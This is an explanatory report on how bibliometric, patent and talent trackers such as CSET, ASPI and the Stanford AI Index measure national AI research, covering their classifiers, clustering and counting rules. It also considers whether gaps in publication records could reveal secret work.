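# Bibliometric and Patent Monitoring of National AI Research

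## What do trackers of national AI research measure, and why look for secrecy in them?

Bibliometrics measures research through records of publications, their authors and their citations. Since the late 2010s, research organizations in the United States and Australia have used it, along with patent records and data on researchers' careers, to track how much work on artificial intelligence (AI) different countries produce. China and the United States get most of the attention, and policymakers and academics use the results to judge which is ahead.

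The trackers count only published work, but some analysts would like to use them to learn about unpublished work too. If a government moves a productive group of AI researchers onto secret projects, their papers should stop appearing and their names should drop out of conference programs. An analyst who has counted those papers for years might notice the gap. It would not show what the group is now doing, but at best it would give the analyst a place to look. Papers also stop appearing for many ordinary reasons, some of which have to do with the databases rather than the laboratories.

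### Papers, patents and people

To count papers, a tracker needs a corpus, meaning a merged collection of publication records. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains one called the Merged Academic Corpus. It holds more than 280 million articles from five sources, including the preprint server arXiv and the open index OpenAlex. "Article" here includes journal papers, conference papers, working papers and preprints. A complete record gives the title, date, venue, authors, their institutions and the works the paper cites, but many records are incomplete.

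Trackers infer a paper's country from its authors' affiliations, meaning the institutions they name on the paper, not from their nationalities. The Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's data arm, says in its *Documentation* for the corpus that affiliation attaches to the paper, so a professor who moves from Georgetown to Oxford counts as American on her earlier papers and British on her later ones. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that CSET's AI counts include a paper once for each country where at least one author's institution is located.

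Coverage is the share of published research that a corpus contains. CSET believes its coverage of English-language research is high. Its coverage of Chinese research is much worse, because many papers appear only in China-based journals that its sources omit. The software that picks out AI papers also works only on those with an English title or abstract. Chinese totals from this corpus are therefore too low, and nobody knows exactly by how much.

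A citation is a reference from one paper to another. Trackers use citations as a rough measure of influence and usually compare papers of the same age, because older papers have had more time to be cited. Some trackers count only the most cited papers.

Patents are the second kind of record. One invention often produces many patent documents because its owner files in several countries or resubmits with corrections. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its Country Activity Tracker, a dashboard of national AI activity, CSET therefore counts patent families, each of which includes all the filings that protect the same invention. It assigns each family to the country of first filing, an imperfect proxy for the country where the inventor works.

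Trackers also follow researchers' careers, usually starting with people who published at a leading conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) took 100 researchers from a 2019 conference sample, all with undergraduate degrees from China and all then at American institutions. It used LinkedIn and personal websites to find where they worked six years later. For those with both a company job and a university title, it used the affiliation on their new papers. Talent studies therefore also depend on publication, and a researcher who has stopped publishing cannot enter the next conference sample.

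### Who runs the trackers

CSET opened in January 2019 to study the security effects of new technologies and advise policymakers. In October 2021, it released a prototype of its Map of Science, which sorts the world's research literature into clusters of related papers. The Country Activity Tracker followed in August 2022. That October, CSET brought both tools together in the Emerging Technology Observatory, a free public platform. In its launch statement, the observatory thanked the Musk Foundation and Open Philanthropy for funding and said it was needed because there is more information about technology than even large, rich organizations can process. CSET's *Emerging Technology Observatory* page now lists tools for subjects including AI laws and the chip supply chain.

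Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that has followed the field since 2017, has a broader scope. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI produces it under a steering committee from universities and industry. Besides research output, the latest edition covers model performance, investment, jobs, energy use and public opinion, as Lynch (2026) summarizes in *Inside the AI Index*.

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, first published the main talent study, the Global AI Talent Tracker, in 2020. It used authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo repeated the study for the 2022 meeting and closed in 2025. In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China published a third edition, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, covering the 2025 meeting. They kept the method but used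 AI tools to handle a far larger sample, about 40 percent of all the meeting's authors.

Of the four trackers, the one from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) has the closest ties to government. ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) traces the project to 2022 and to an Australian government list of technologies critical to the national interest. The US State Department, the Australian government and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, paid for the first version, according to ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026). Since 2025 ASPI has sold access by subscription. The current (2026) edition compares countries by their papers from 2021 to 2025 in 74 technologies, several of them in AI. According to ASPI's *Research* FAQ, the tracker will add the 2026 papers in June 2027 and patents at an unspecified later date.

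### Ranking countries and warning of change

Most of this work ranks countries by how much research they produce, or how good it is. ASPI ranks them by their number of papers in the most cited 10 percent of each field over a rolling five-year window. It also rates the risk that one country will monopolize a technology, again by comparing countries. The risk is "high" when a country publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as its nearest competitor and is home to at least eight of the top ten institutions. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article in The Strategist on the institute's own site, describes the count as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future level in a technology, not its present level.

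A warning question is about whether a country is doing something now that it was not doing before. CSET has tried to answer this kind of question as well. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) built a database of Chinese people, institutions and projects working toward broadly capable AI, and a prototype "watchboard" on top of it. They called it an "indications and warning" tool, a term from intelligence work for watching an adversary for early signs of a move. According to a CSET notice, its purpose is to track China's progress and provide timely alerts. Hannas and colleagues argued that the United States had no such monitoring system for science and technology, and acknowledged that they might have missed something important in a provincial laboratory, or "hiding in plain sight."

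The idea is older than CSET. IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) on the hypothesis that an emerging technology leaves discernible traces in papers and patents. Its contractors built software to find those traces in English and Chinese. IARPA's FUSE program page lists Dewey Murdick as the program's manager, and he later conceived CSET's Map of Science. But FUSE looked for growth. An analyst who sees a new technical term spreading through the literature can open the papers and read who is doing what, but has nothing to read when papers stop appearing. Even if the FUSE hypothesis is entirely right, it may lend little support to the idea that secrecy is detectable.

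It helps to write a tracker's count as a product:

papers on record = work done × share published × coverage

Here "work done" means the number of papers the research would yield if its authors published all of it. This is a simplification that leaves out mistakes about which papers concern AI and which country they belong to. To rank countries by the work they do, an analyst needs the last two factors to be roughly equal across countries. To detect new secrecy in one country, the analyst looks for a fall in the middle factor and needs the other two to be predictable over time.

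A flaw in a corpus can therefore make it unreliable for ranking countries but not for tracking trends, or the reverse. A corpus that has always missed half of a country's journals will rank that country too low, but may still show its trend clearly. If a corpus loses access to those journals in a single year, the country may keep its place in the ranking, but its output will appear to plunge just as it would in a clampdown.

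A country's total number of papers would not reveal a small move into secret research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country publishes 50,000 AI papers a year and that the total usually changes by 5 percent, or 2,500 papers, each year. If the state took 200 leading researchers who each publish two papers a year into secret work, the total would fall by at most 400 papers, well within the usual change. To find the loss, an analyst would have to look at single institutions, narrow topics or named people, where the public tools are weakest. CSET advises against using its Country Activity Tracker to research individual authors or organizations. In its corpus, one person's papers can be split between different versions of a name, so the author seems to have written fewer than she has.

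The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for CSET's Map of Science advises against using the Map to study subjects that researchers seldom publish on openly, such as "classified government research, trade secrets, or commercially sensitive R&D." It also advises against drawing definitive conclusions about Chinese research trends or very recent trends. The Map is a snapshot that shows which clusters have grown, but not how the people in a field have changed over the years. In describing the corpus behind the Map, the Observatory adds that military and commercial research may never be written up, and that it cannot tell how much of this hidden work exists.

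In terms of the product above, CSET concedes that the share published is unknown, so researchers can't estimate the amount of hidden work from the corpus alone. It may still be possible to detect a sudden change in that share. This is a weaker goal, but the hope of finding secrecy in these data depends on it.

### Classified, redirected and commercially secret work

Imagine a university group that publishes regularly on coordinating swarms of drones, and then goes quiet.

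One possibility is that the work is now classified: the defense ministry has taken over the project, and the law forbids the group to disclose its results. Another is that the work has been redirected, meaning moved from open projects to state or military ones, whether or not the state formally classifies it. For example, the group may have moved to a military institute to adapt its methods to the navy's drones. No law stops it from publishing, but nobody there has the time or any reason to write papers. Redirection comes up often in discussions of China because its policy of civil–military fusion ties civilian research to defense. ASPI keeps a separate China Defence Universities Tracker, and The Strategist recommends reading the two ASPI trackers side by side to see how China's research strengths line up with that system.

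The third possibility is commercial secrecy, which involves no government. A drone manufacturer hires the group and keeps its methods secret so that competitors cannot copy them. Such secrecy is common in AI. Lynch reports that the largest AI companies increasingly withhold their training code and the sizes of their datasets and models.

All three would leave the same gap in a corpus. Classified work may also leave no gap, because a group can do it on some days and publish harmless papers on others, so its record looks normal throughout.

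### Indicators, baselines and confounds

An indicator is an observable change that is more likely if hidden work exists than if it does not. Writing H for "hidden work exists" and E for the change, E is an indicator of H when P(E | H) > P(E | not H). If half of all research groups stop publishing for a year at some point, whether or not anyone has recruited them for secret work, then a year without publications is not an indicator, even if it looks suspicious in a particular case.

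To judge a change in a country's research output, analysts need a baseline, which is the output they would expect if nothing unusual had happened. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research, similarly defines surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. The baseline often differs from last year's figure. If a topic is growing by 20 percent a year and a country published 100 papers on it last year, the baseline is 120, so another 100 is a shortfall of 20. The baseline also has to allow for delays in adding papers to databases. CSET warns that its data for the two most recent years may be materially incomplete, so comparing those years directly with earlier ones would show almost every country slowing down at once.

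A confound is a cause other than hidden work that produces the same change in the data. Some confounds come from the counting rules. For example, if joint papers count in full for each country, ten papers written together by a group in Beijing and a group in Boston give each country a count of ten. If the groups stop collaborating and write five papers each, each country's count falls to five, even though both groups are doing as much work as before and hiding none of it.

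Other gaps in the record come from lost access to data. Earlier versions of CSET's corpus contained more Chinese-language publications than the current one. The Emerging Technology Observatory attributes the loss to Chinese policies that have made such data hard to obtain from abroad. These policies shrank the Chinese record that foreign analysts can count, but the missing papers are still published work, so their absence is not evidence that their authors have moved to secret projects.

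## How are papers identified as AI and mapped into research clusters?

Two researchers at American universities and one at a Chinese university might post a paper on coordinating drone swarms to arXiv in December 2025, then present it at a conference in May 2026. Before the paper can count toward either country's AI output, CSET's software has to recognize that the preprint and the conference paper are the same work, locate the authors' institutions, and classify the paper as AI. The software also places the paper in a research cluster, which an algorithm forms from papers that cite or resemble one another. An error at any of these steps can look like a change in what researchers publish.

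### Merging the records

CSET's Merged Academic Corpus combines records from The Lens, arXiv, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Papers with Code. The software collects new records every week, although some sources update only once a quarter. It will probably collect the drone paper several times, because the larger indexes may list the preprint and the conference version separately.

To find duplicates, the software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from every title and abstract. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), it then treats two records as one article if any of these conditions holds:

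- They match on at least two of four items: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).
- They match on one of those items and also on the year or the authors' surnames.
- Their titles and abstracts, taken together, are nearly identical, and the year is the same.

An unchanged title and the same surnames are enough to match the two versions of the drone paper. The versions have different DOIs and years, so if the authors had also given the conference version a new title, rewritten the abstract and added references, the two would fail every test and count as separate papers.

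A merged record takes the earliest year in any source, which puts the drone paper in 2025. If the sources list several venues, the software uses the one whose name comes last in dictionary order, a rule ETO calls semi-arbitrary. A paper on arXiv and in *Nature* is listed under *Nature*, but one on arXiv and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* is listed under arXiv. Analysts studying shifts between venues would need to use the original sources. Of all records, 25 percent have no venue, 21 percent have no author and 51 percent have no abstract.

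### Countries and credit

For each author, the software looks up the affiliation printed on the paper in the Research Organization Registry, a public list that gives each institution's country. If the institution is not listed, a CSET model tries to identify the country. This often fails, leaving 28 percent of the distinct organizations in the corpus without a country. The software does not link parts of an organization to the whole, so "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" are separate entries.

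The drone paper now has two American authors and one Chinese author, and there are two common ways to share out the credit.

| Counting rule | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

CSET says in *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* that it uses full counting because papers don't show how much each author contributed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also uses full counting, while ASPI uses author-weighted fractions.

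The choice between full and fractional counting affects how much a country's count changes when a paper's authorship changes. If the Chinese author leaves the project and the Americans finish it alone, China loses a whole paper under full counting but only a third of one under fractional counting. The American count for the paper stays at one under full counting and rises from two-thirds to one under fractional counting. Joint work is common enough for this to matter. In 2021, 28 percent of highly cited AI papers with an American affiliation were US–China collaborations, as were about 17 percent of those with a Chinese affiliation.

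CSET compared its results with ASPI's for highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022. ASPI found that China was ahead of the United States in machine learning and about level with it in natural language processing (software that handles human language). CSET found that the United States was ahead in both. The two groups also used different corpora and different methods for finding relevant papers and ranking citations, so the comparison does not show how much of the disagreement came from the counting rule.

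### Deciding what counts as AI

There is no generally accepted test for whether a paper is about AI. ETO's *New features* explains that publication records mostly use traditional disciplines, keyword searches fail when vocabulary changes, and experts cannot read millions of papers. CSET relies on subject tags from arXiv, which authors assign to their own papers and volunteer editors correct. It counts a paper as AI-relevant if the paper would probably receive an AI tag if uploaded there.

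To apply this definition, CSET trained a language model called SPECTER on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) describes a version that counts six arXiv categories as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, language, computer vision, robotics and multiagent systems. CSET then runs its classifiers on the other papers from 2010 onward. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a paper with no English text for the classifiers to process gets a blank instead of a "not AI" label. Such papers are still left out of the AI count.

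The classifier would probably label the drone paper as AI, since the paper concerns robotics and multiagent systems. But the classifier uses only the title and abstract. If the same authors described their next paper in the language of control engineering, the classifier might miss it, and their AI output would seem to fall even though they were doing the same work.

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Precision is the share of the papers it flags that really belong to the subject. Recall is the share of the papers that really belong that it flags. Together they show how far off a total will be:

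papers flagged ÷ papers that truly belong = recall ÷ precision

On a test set of arXiv papers, the AI classifier had 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall. The papers it missed nearly balanced those it wrongly included, so it flagged about 98 papers for every 100 actual AI papers. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) gives error rates for three newer classifiers. The table also includes CSET's classifier for AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems reliable and keep them from doing harm.

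| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Flagged per 100 true papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 89% | 87% | 98 |
| AI safety | 73.1% | 79.8% | 109 |
| Cybersecurity | 80% | 75% | 94 |
| Development of large language models | 88% | 100% | 114 |
| Chip design and fabrication | 86% | 73% | 85 |

The AI safety classifier has the lowest precision, with more than a quarter of the papers it flags not being about AI safety. This is partly because people disagree about which papers count as AI safety research. ETO staff labeled 2,806 papers by hand, and when other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of them, the two sets of labels agreed only 75 percent of the time. CSET then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them matching keywords, venues or dates, and used them to label training data for the final model.

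These error rates apply to the test sets and may not carry over to the whole corpus. AI papers make up a much larger share of arXiv than of the world's literature, and a classifier's precision falls when AI papers are rarer. Suppose a hypothetical classifier finds 87 percent of AI papers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a set of 10,000 papers, half of them about AI, it flags 4,350 correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of 99 percent. If only 400 of the 10,000 are about AI, it flags 348 correctly and 96 wrongly, and its precision drops to 78 percent.

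Schoeberl and colleagues ran the AI classifier on papers from leading AI conferences. It flagged 81 percent of them, when ideally it would have flagged all. That figure may be too high, because the classifier's training data included many of the same papers. Some of the papers it missed, such as a study of an anonymous online marketplace, could reasonably be classed as not AI. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained a new classifier on labels assigned by a GPT chatbot. It reached 82 percent accuracy, nine percentage points higher than the model trained on arXiv's own labels. Outside CSET, *An ensemble approach for research article classification* combines several models and reports about 97 percent recall and 92 percent precision on the Web of Science database.

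### How much AI research is there?

Schoeberl and colleagues also tested how much the definition of an AI paper matters by using four methods to find AI papers among 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward. The first was a search for 139 English and Chinese keywords. The second used "fields of study," which compares a paper's text with Wikipedia articles about each field. The third was the arXiv-trained classifier, and the fourth accepted every paper in a cluster if most of the cluster appeared to be about AI.

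| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese affiliation | With a US affiliation | Share of top conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 81% |
| Clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 76% |

Together, the four methods identified 5 million papers as AI, but only about 595,000 of them, or 12 percent, appeared in all four sets of results. The fields-of-study method and the arXiv-trained classifier found almost exactly the same number of papers, yet only 56 percent of each method's papers appeared in the other's results.

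The definition of an AI paper also affects national comparisons. China has about 3.4 times as many papers as the United States by keywords, but about 2.7 times as many by the arXiv-trained classifier. If a tracker switched from keywords to the classifier between editions, the ratio could fall by a fifth without any change in research. Analysts therefore have to apply one definition to every year to detect a real fall.

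Stanford HAI's AI Index counts about 258,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013 and 6.3 percent more than in 2023. Stanford HAI takes its records from OpenAlex and uses a classifier that matches titles and abstracts to a list of 15,000 computer science topics. It counts only English-language work within computer science, where AI accounts for 40.9 percent of all publications. A medical paper that uses a neural network to read scans might therefore be in CSET's count but not in Stanford's.

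The AI Index also lists the 100 most cited AI papers from each year and counts how many have authors in each country.

| Year of publication | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Under full counting, a joint paper appears in both columns. In 2024, the ten leading places have a total of 155 credits for 100 papers. Hong Kong, which the index counts separately from mainland China, has 15 of those credits.

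With only 100 papers on the list each year, chance can noticeably change a country's count. If each place were an independent draw, the count for a country with about a third of the list would typically vary by about five papers around its average, and the difference between two years would typically vary by almost seven. Chance could therefore explain China's gain of seven papers in 2024, but the American fall of 18 over three years is harder to explain that way. The 2024 list may also change as its papers gather more citations.

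### Building the clusters

Country totals are too coarse to show what one research group is doing, so CSET also divides the literature into narrow clusters. It derives these from the papers themselves rather than from a preset list of subjects. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes the method as follows.

1. The software builds a network of papers. It links papers that cite one another and papers whose titles and abstracts have similar meanings, as judged by a language model that works in many languages.
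2. It sets aside papers with too little information. To stay in, a paper must be more than 1,000 days old, cite at least one other paper and have at least one citation itself. A paper more than four years old can also stay in if it cites at least ten others.
3. A procedure called the Leiden algorithm tries many ways of dividing the network into groups and keeps the one with the highest modularity. Modularity measures how much denser the links are inside the groups than they would be if papers had landed in groups at random.
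4. Because the algorithm involves chance, different runs can put the same paper in different groups. The software discards links that make the result unstable and runs the algorithm again.
5. It dissolves groups with fewer than 50 papers and moves their members to the remaining group with the strongest connection. It then attaches the papers it set aside in the same way.

The result is nearly 92,000 clusters, most with hundreds of papers. Under the age rule in the second step, the drone paper could not help shape a cluster until the second half of 2028. Until then, it can only join one that older papers have formed.

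Clusters can be quite specific. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) used an earlier version of the map to find the AI clusters with the highest concentration of papers affiliated with the US Department of Defense. One of the top ten had key phrases such as "unmanned aerial vehicles" and "cooperative search algorithm," so it might have included the drone paper. They counted a cluster as AI if more than half its papers were about AI. The public Map of Science uses a looser filter that returns any cluster where at least 10 percent of recent papers are about AI.

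Until December 2025, CSET built its clusters from citations alone. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that this sometimes grouped papers on very different subjects only because one cited another. CSET added text similarity to make each cluster more coherent. This should also help with new papers, which have a title and abstract but have had little time to attract citations. The old and new clusters do not correspond one to one, and ETO tells users to treat the new ones as separate entities, so the disappearance of a cluster in December 2025 is not evidence that its field disappeared.

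A cluster is also narrower than what researchers usually call a topic. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, checked this on an early citation-only map using review articles, which usually survey one coherent subject. On average, only 24 percent of the papers a review cited were in the same cluster as the review. The new method may do better, but a topic can still be spread over many clusters. If a group's papers stop appearing in one cluster, an analyst should check the neighboring ones before concluding that the group has stopped publishing.

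### Growth ratings and forecasts

The Map of Science gives each cluster a growth rating, which compares its growth over the past three years with that of all other clusters. A rating of 90 means the cluster grew faster than 90 percent of them. A cluster's rating can therefore fall while its output rises, if other clusters grow faster.

The map also forecasts which clusters will have "extreme growth," meaning that their share of the world's papers will grow by at least 8 percent a year over the next three years, or about 26 percent in total. If world output grows by 5 percent a year, a cluster must publish about 13 percent more papers each year to qualify.

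The original forecast came from Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020). It beat the accuracy benchmarks of IARPA's FUSE program in six of nine major fields of science and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines. Rahkovsky and colleagues applied it to CSET's corpus with the following formula:

score = 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.292 × growth stage + 0.113 × top venues + 0.1 × citation vitality

Paper vitality measures how recent a cluster's papers are. Each paper scores 1 if it is from the current year, 1/2 if it is from last year and 1/4 if it is from three years ago, and the cluster gets the average. Growth stage is 1 for a cluster whose share of world output is at its peak this year and 1/5 for one that peaked four years ago. "Top venues" is the logarithm of the number of the cluster's papers in 250 leading journals and conferences. Citation vitality measures how recent the citations to the cluster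 are. The researchers put all four measures on a common scale and added them up. They then ranked the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 papers in the past year and forecast extreme growth for the top 2,000.

To test the method, they went back to 2014, 2015 and 2016, made forecasts from the data of the time and compared them with what happened over the next three years. They scored the results with the critical success index:

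CSI = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms + missed cases)

A perfect forecast scores 1. The average score was 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI clusters. On nine maps that differed only in the random starting point of the clustering, the AI score ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because each run put different papers in the AI clusters. Klavans and colleagues had scored between 0.2 and 0.33 on Scopus, a smaller database with cleaner records.

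The forecast did worse in use than in these tests. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, can't be lower than the CSI, because its denominator leaves out missed cases. The average CSI of 0.17 in the tests therefore implies a precision of at least about 17 percent. In use, it was only about 10 percent, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. Fewer than 9 percent of the clusters in ETO's newer training data had extreme growth. If that was also true of the clusters in the old forecast, its alarms were hardly better than picking clusters at random.

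ETO has replaced the formula with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its past output, share of preprints and international collaborations. ETO reports large gains in predictive power, though the new model is harder to explain. To test the model, ETO held back a fifth of the clusters but used the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022, for training and testing. The test therefore shows how well the model handles unfamiliar clusters but not unfamiliar years. Its current forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody will be able to check them fully for several years.

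About nine in ten of the clusters that the old model predicted would boom did not, so an analyst had no reason to suspect secrecy when a predicted boom failed to happen. The new model would be a more useful baseline for spotting secrecy only if most of the booms it predicted happened.

### What a map of the present leaves out

The map reconstructs the past by sorting the papers in its current clusters by year of publication. This shows how many of a cluster's papers came out in 2020, for example, but not what the research area looked like that year, when some of those papers may have belonged to a different community. The Emerging Technology Observatory notes that the map cannot show clusters branching, budding or merging.

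The map gains new clusters only when the software does a full recalculation, most recently in December 2025. Between recalculations, the software adds each new paper to an existing cluster and leaves earlier papers where they are. If drone researchers started a new line of work in 2026, their papers would be scattered among older clusters until the next recalculation. Their original cluster might seem to slow down in the meantime, even though they were publishing as much as before.

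Fixing the set of papers or authors before counting by year is a safer way to measure change. CSET makes this partly possible by releasing its AI labels for papers in OpenAlex, with monthly updates. An analyst who saves each release can see whether a low count for 2025 rises as late records arrive, which they could not see from the map alone.

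## What do patents and talent data add?

Either patent records or talent studies might help explain why a research group has stopped publishing papers. The group may still be filing patents, which list the inventors and owners of new technology. Talent studies show where published researchers now work.

### From application to grant

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. In exchange, the owner must describe the invention well enough for other specialists to understand it. *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas and Murdick, 2020) describes the usual steps for getting a patent.

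1. The inventor files an application.
2. The patent office keeps it confidential, in most countries for 18 months after the first filing, and then publishes it.
3. An examiner checks whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and negotiates with the applicant over how much the patent should cover.
4. If they agree, the office grants the patent and issues a second document. Only then can the owner enforce it.

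In the United States, the average time from application to grant was just under two years in 2020. Chinese applicants can wait up to three years before requesting an examination, so the time from filing to grant in China may be less than two years or more than four.

These delays make patents a slow way to notice that a group has stopped. Suppose the drone researchers file one last application in December 2026 and then move to work they cannot patent. Until the office publishes that application in June 2028, their published applications will look the same as if they were still filing, and a count of grants may still include new patents of theirs in 2031. A preprint can appear within days of being finished, so a gap in papers shows up much sooner. Some applications never appear because a government has put them under a secrecy order.

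A patent applies only in the country whose office granted it, so one invention can have a family of patents. Counting patents by office does not show where inventors work, because about half of applications to the US office come from abroad.

### Picking out AI patents

Examiners tag each application with subject codes from two international schemes, the Cooperative Patent Classification and the International Patent Classification. Thomas and Murdick combined these codes with keyword searches to find AI patents. For January 2000 to March 2020, they found 230,855 published applications and 56,677 granted patents, which together made up 155,770 patent families. They then sorted the families by AI technique, function and field of application. A patent on a car that obeys spoken commands might be listed under machine learning, speech processing and transportation.

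The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) uses machine learning models instead. For *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, it ran them on 13.2 million patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023 to look for eight component technologies of AI.

Patent law limits what patent data can show about AI research. Courts treat algorithms as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent, and since the US Supreme Court's *Alice* decision in 2014, running such an idea on an ordinary computer has not been enough to make it patentable. Applicants have to show something more, such as a practical use. A better general method for training neural networks may therefore be harder to patent than a medical scanner that uses a neural network. As a result, patents are a better guide to where companies apply AI than to progress in its basic methods.

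China also grants "utility models," which are cheaper than invention patents, last only ten years and get a lighter examination. They outnumber invention patents in China overall, but they cannot protect software. Thomas and Murdick found that utility models made up about 3 percent of Chinese AI patents, so they inflate the AI totals only slightly.

### Why China leads in patents and the United States in citations

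Patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010, according to Stanford HAI. China accounted for about 98,000 of them and the United States for about 16,000. The ranking of countries is very different when measured by forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patent filings. Analysts often use them as a sign of influence.

| | Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | Share of forward citations to AI patents granted 2010–24 | AI patents still uncited after ten years |
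|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.1% | 51.9% | 19% |
| China | 74.2% | 29.8% | 44% |
| Europe | 3.0% | 4.2% | 35% |

The first two columns cover different years, which explains part of the gap. The American share of new AI patents peaked at 42.8 percent in 2015, when China's was under 20 percent. Patents from 2015 have had a decade to collect citations. Most AI patents receive their first citation after two to three years, so the many Chinese patents from 2024 have had time to collect very few. The last column is a fairer comparison because it tracks patents by age, and it still shows American patents well ahead.

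Government subsidies also gave Chinese companies more reason to file weak patent applications. Thomas and Murdick report that applications for invention patents in China rose from 241,000 in 2009 to 1.4 million in 2019, almost 90 percent of them from domestic applicants. Over the same period, US applications rose from 456,000 to 621,000. Critics argued that the subsidies and tax breaks rewarded quantity, noting that in 2017 only 26 percent of Chinese residents' applications led to a grant, compared with 68 percent of foreigners' applications in China.

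There were signs of improvement by 2019, when Chinese examiners granted 45 percent of the applications they considered. That is close to the American rate, although it excludes applications that nobody asked the office to examine. Stanford HAI's figures count only granted patents, so rejected applications do not inflate them. Subsidies could still have increased the number of patents granted for minor inventions.

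In January 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidizing patent applications by that June and to phase out their remaining patent subsidies by 2025. The number of AI patents granted worldwide still rose by 8.2 percent in 2024. China accounts for most of those patents, so its grants cannot have collapsed by then, but many of the 2024 grants came from applications filed years earlier. If Chinese patenting falls in the late 2020s, the loss of subsidies will be an obvious explanation other than secrecy.

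Foreign filing is another common test of quality. Filing in several countries is expensive, so owners tend to do it only for inventions they think are worth protecting. In 2016, Chinese applicants filed only 4 percent of their applications abroad, while American applicants filed over 40 percent. Chinese filings abroad grew from 29,000 in 2013 to 66,000 in 2018. In 2019, China overtook the United States in applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which simplifies filing in many countries at once. But Chinese applicants filed about 1.25 million applications at home that year, so foreign filing was probably still rare. These figures cover all technologies, not just AI, and a company that sells only in China has little reason to file elsewhere, even for a good invention.

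A patent filed only at home may also receive fewer citations, since foreign applicants and examiners are less likely to find it. According to Stanford HAI, inventors in every country mostly cite patents from their own country, a pattern researchers have documented since the 1990s. Taken alone, this home bias should favor China, whose inventors file most of the new patents. It favors the United States only if American filings each contain many more citations.

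A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Two countries each produce 100 patents of equal quality. Each filing in country A cites ten earlier patents, and each filing in country B cites two. In both countries, 80 percent of citations go to domestic patents and the rest go to the other country's. Country A's patents then receive 840 citations, 800 from home and 40 from abroad. Country B's receive 360, 160 from home and 200 from abroad. Country A gets 70 percent of all citations even though its patents are no better, and its filings cite B's patents five times as often as B's filings cite A's.

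Stanford HAI found a similar imbalance in the real data, where American filings often cite Chinese patents but Chinese filings cite American ones much less. If American patents led only because they were better, Chinese inventors should cite them heavily. Different citation habits probably account for a good part of the American lead. Neither the 74 percent nor the 52 percent is a reliable measure of which country invents more.

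### Patent clusters

CSET also groups patents into clusters. It starts with 130 million patent documents and merges them into 70 million families. Its software then clusters the families by citations and similar text, as it does with papers, but it also compares the descriptions of their classification codes.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the software runs the Leiden algorithm five times and keeps a link only if the two patent families it joins land in the same cluster in at least two runs. The software sets aside recent or uncited papers before clustering but does not do this for patents, so a new patent can help form a cluster at the next full recalculation. This process produces 116,370 clusters.

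CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Patent Clusters* found at least one AI patent in 30,841 patent clusters, or 26.5 percent of the total. One patent is a very low threshold, so the count includes a cluster on editing the genes of soybeans and other crops, where fewer than 5 percent of the patents involve AI. The share is between 25 and 50 percent in a cluster on predicting leaks during drilling, where China National Petroleum Corporation and Sinopec are the leading patent holders, and above 75 percent in a cluster on computer chips modeled on the brain, where IBM and Qualcomm lead. CSET suggests that a low share may mean an industry has only begun to use AI, or that AI is one of several ways to do the same task.

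The Emerging Technology Observatory displays the clusters in its Map of Patents, which draws on 107 patent offices. For each cluster, the map shows the leading inventors and owners, how many patent families have filings in more than one country, and how often the patents cite research papers. If members of the drone group turned up as inventors on a manufacturer's patents, an analyst would have an ordinary explanation for the missing papers. However, the map lists only the most prolific inventors in each cluster, and the Observatory warns that the tool is not built for looking up individual inventors.

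Changes also appear late in the Map. Its growth rating uses the date of a patent family's first grant, which can come years after the invention. Its grant rates leave out the latest three years because patent offices are still examining many applications from those years. Like the Map of Science, it shows only the current landscape, and it contains no classified patents or unpatented inventions.

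### Where elite researchers work

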